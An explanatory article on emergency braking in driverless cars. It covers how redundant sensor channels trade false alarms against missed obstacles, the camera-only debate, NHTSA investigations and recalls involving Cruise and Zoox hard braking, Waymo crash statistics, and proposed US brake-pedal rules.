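Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology, has proposed using two independent perception channels. One uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, so a weakness in one type of sensor does not affect both.

The benefit depends on how the car combines them. Let f be the chance that a channel mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle, and m the chance that it misses a real one. If the channels make errors independently and the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle:

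false alarms = f₁f₂

missed detections = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

If the car brakes when either channel detects one:

false alarms = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

missed detections = m₁m₂

Suppose a robotaxi drives 100,000 km a year and passes five harmless reflectors per kilometre, as in the earlier base-rate example. Each channel wrongly classifies one harmless object in 10,000 as an obstacle and misses one real obstacle in 100.

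| When the car brakes | False brakings | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, used alone, detects an obstacle | 50 a year | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two channels agree | one in 200 years | 1 in 50 |
| Either of two channels detects an obstacle | 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two of three channels agree | one in 67 years | 1 in 3,400 |

If the car brakes only when both channels detect an obstacle, false braking almost disappears, but the number of missed obstacles doubles. Braking when either channel detects one has the opposite effect. With a third channel, braking when at least two detect an obstacle can reduce both kinds of error.

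The error rates are far higher than these results if the channels share causes of error. Suppose that 5% of each channel's errors have a cause that affects both. If both channels must agree before the car brakes, it brakes falsely two or three times a year instead of once in 200 years. If either channel alone can trigger braking, the car misses one obstacle in about 1,700 instead of one in 10,000.

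Using different sensors does not remove every shared cause of error. The parked car on a bend, described earlier, can cause false braking even if both channels identify it correctly, and heavy rain can affect cameras, lidar and radar at the same time.

Mobileye's 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* allows for this in its analysis of three subsystems that decide by majority. If each subsystem makes a given type of error with a probability of at most p, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

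P ≤ 3cp²

The 3 is the number of pairs among three subsystems, and c measures how much their errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent, c = 1. In the example above, a shared cause behind 5% of errors makes c about 6 for missed obstacles but about 500 for false alarms, because a small shared cause matters more when errors are rarer.

The paper proposes separate subsystems partly to make testing practical. By its calculation, a company would have to record the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year to test the whole sensing system directly. Each subsystem can be much less reliable than the whole, so testing it takes far less data. But separate tests cannot measure c, which depends on how often the subsystems fail together. Such joint failures are rare and therefore hard to observe.

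*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar calculation for two sensing channels. It sets a target of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could make the car unsafe. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours between failures of both, ten times the target.

This multiplication treats two failures as simultaneous if they happen within the same hour. Brief failures would overlap less often, but shared causes could easily outweigh that advantage. If only one failure in 100 had a cause that affected both channels, they would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

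Perception errors can cause collisions only in critical situations. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, takes this into account. Using data from German motorways, it calculates that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) to average a million hours between collisions.

A driverless car could also brake gently when either channel detects an obstacle and brake hard only when both do. In the example, nearly all the 100 false alarms a year would then cause only mild slowing. Gentle braking can be enough when only one channel detects a real obstacle, if it does so early. At 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 67 m.

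### The case for a single camera-based system

Tesla relies on cameras and a single learned driving system, without lidar or a separate radar channel. Supporters argue that people drive mainly by sight, so cameras should be enough. Using only cameras also avoids radar clutter and the need to decide which type of sensor to trust. Cameras are cheap enough to put in millions of cars, and their recordings can be used to train the system on rare situations.

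An end-to-end network learns the whole task, so it also has the advantage of not having to pass its conclusions through a series of separate programs. It could in principle keep the kind of information that Uber's software discarded, although developers might find it harder to work out why it made a mistake.

Waymo partly agrees with this argument. It prefers fewer, larger models because they improve with more data and computing power, but it still wants several sensors and an independent check. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "hallucinate", or produce false results. Waymo has a commercial interest in this debate because its rivals hope to catch up with simpler systems.

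The best evidence for Tesla's approach is that it now carries passengers. NHTSA confirmed in 2026 that Tesla had put its driverless Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas. This shows that a car with this design can work in traffic, but not how safely.

The Next Web reported that Tesla's Austin robotaxi service had been involved in 14 crashes since its launch. The news site Electrek calculated that this was about four times the rate for human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven. The comparison may also be unfair because human drivers often don't report minor collisions. The figures also don't show whether cameras, the single network or something else caused the crashes.

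A company can choose its sensors and its software architecture separately. It could add an independent checker to a camera-only car, or use lidar and radar with an end-to-end network. The case for one learned system is stronger for ordinary driving than for emergencies, where mistakes are dangerous and examples are rare. A camera-only car also has no other type of sensor to detect an obstacle that glare or darkness hides from its cameras.

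### Investigations of needless hard braking

NHTSA has investigated two robotaxi companies because their cars braked hard unexpectedly and other road users hit them from behind. It opened the first case in December 2022, after three such collisions involving cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard. The agency found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and caused injuries. The ten crashes amount to one for about every 760 instances of hard braking, but that count includes justified braking, so the rate for needless braking alone could be quite different.

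Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) explains that the problem arose when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The software could mispredict the path of the vehicle or cyclist, measure it less precisely because it was so close, or brake for an unrelated supposed danger ahead. Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024. By then it had improved the software's perception, prediction and planning.

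Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and identified eight collisions, not ten, that might be related to the problem. NHTSA closed the investigation after the recall and after Cruise provided data showing that hard braking had become less common.

The second case involved two Zoox test cars, both with safety drivers. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, one braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind while apparently trying to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the other car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

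NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions with vulnerable road users to hard braking by Zoox cars. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025, four months after it finished installing an update. Zoox maintained that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm minor. It reported that neither problem had happened again after 28 April 2024.

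The software in both companies' cars sometimes braked because someone was approaching from behind. Braking is a poor response because it closes the gap faster. Ordinary AEB responds mainly to what is ahead, but a driverless car has to predict the movements of everyone around it, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

Several later cases involved the opposite error, in which the car failed to recognise a danger. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* followed a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the software could treat its prediction of another vehicle's movements as more certain than it was, leaving the Zoox car unable to avoid that vehicle.

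In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire because its software had not responded properly to heavy smoke. It then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis and reports no injuries. The car braked hard because it had not recognised the smoke early enough to slow down gently or stay away.

Waymo also issued two recalls of its 4,488 cars in November 2026 because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). NHTSA is investigating crashes involving Avride's cars, which may have driven too assertively, according to *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Reuters, 2026).

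These cases do not show whether false braking by robotaxis has become less frequent since 2022, because investigations follow crashes and complaints, and most false braking causes neither.

### Overall crash rates

Driverless fleets can have low crash rates for reasons unrelated to emergency braking. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: any injury, serious injury or worse, and airbag deployment.

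These figures are strong evidence about the whole system, but they don't isolate the contribution of emergency braking. A computer doesn't drink, look at a phone or get tired, and a car that keeps a longer gap and slows down near parked vehicles needs to brake hard less often.

Developers could estimate the collision checker's effect separately by replaying recorded drives in simulation with the checker turned off. They could also publish how often it intervenes and how many of those interventions were necessary. Zoox has published its method for assessing safety and its aim of being significantly safer than human drivers, but The Next Web (2026) points out that the company has not released its fleet's crash rate.

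Staged emergencies provide more direct evidence. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes how Waymo tests its cars in situations where another road user creates a danger that requires urgent action. Such tests can include rare emergencies that a fleet might not meet for years, but they cannot include every possible one.

Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the danger, which is a higher standard than an average driver. Koopman objects that the comparison begins only when the danger becomes visible, so a car can do well by reacting quickly even if it was going too fast beforehand.

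### Braking rules for cars without pedals

American law still requires a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 specifies a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing these requirements for vehicles without manual controls. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars, but the agency would test them differently. Vehicles that keep their pedals, including Waymo's, would have to meet all the existing requirements. NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

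A company that wants to sell or operate cars without pedals can already apply for an exemption, but only for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. Under the proposal, companies would no longer need this exemption for the brakes. Until NHTSA adopts it, the current standard applies. The agency is investigating how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which lacks the usual human controls, meets all federal safety standards.

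The proposal covers whether the brakes can stop the car on command, but not whether the software will recognise an obstacle and give that command, or how often it may brake needlessly. In *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA promises separate safety requirements for how driverless cars perform in real traffic. It had not proposed any by the end of June 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Meanwhile, the agency can investigate unsafe braking and oversee recalls, as it did with Cruise and Zoox.
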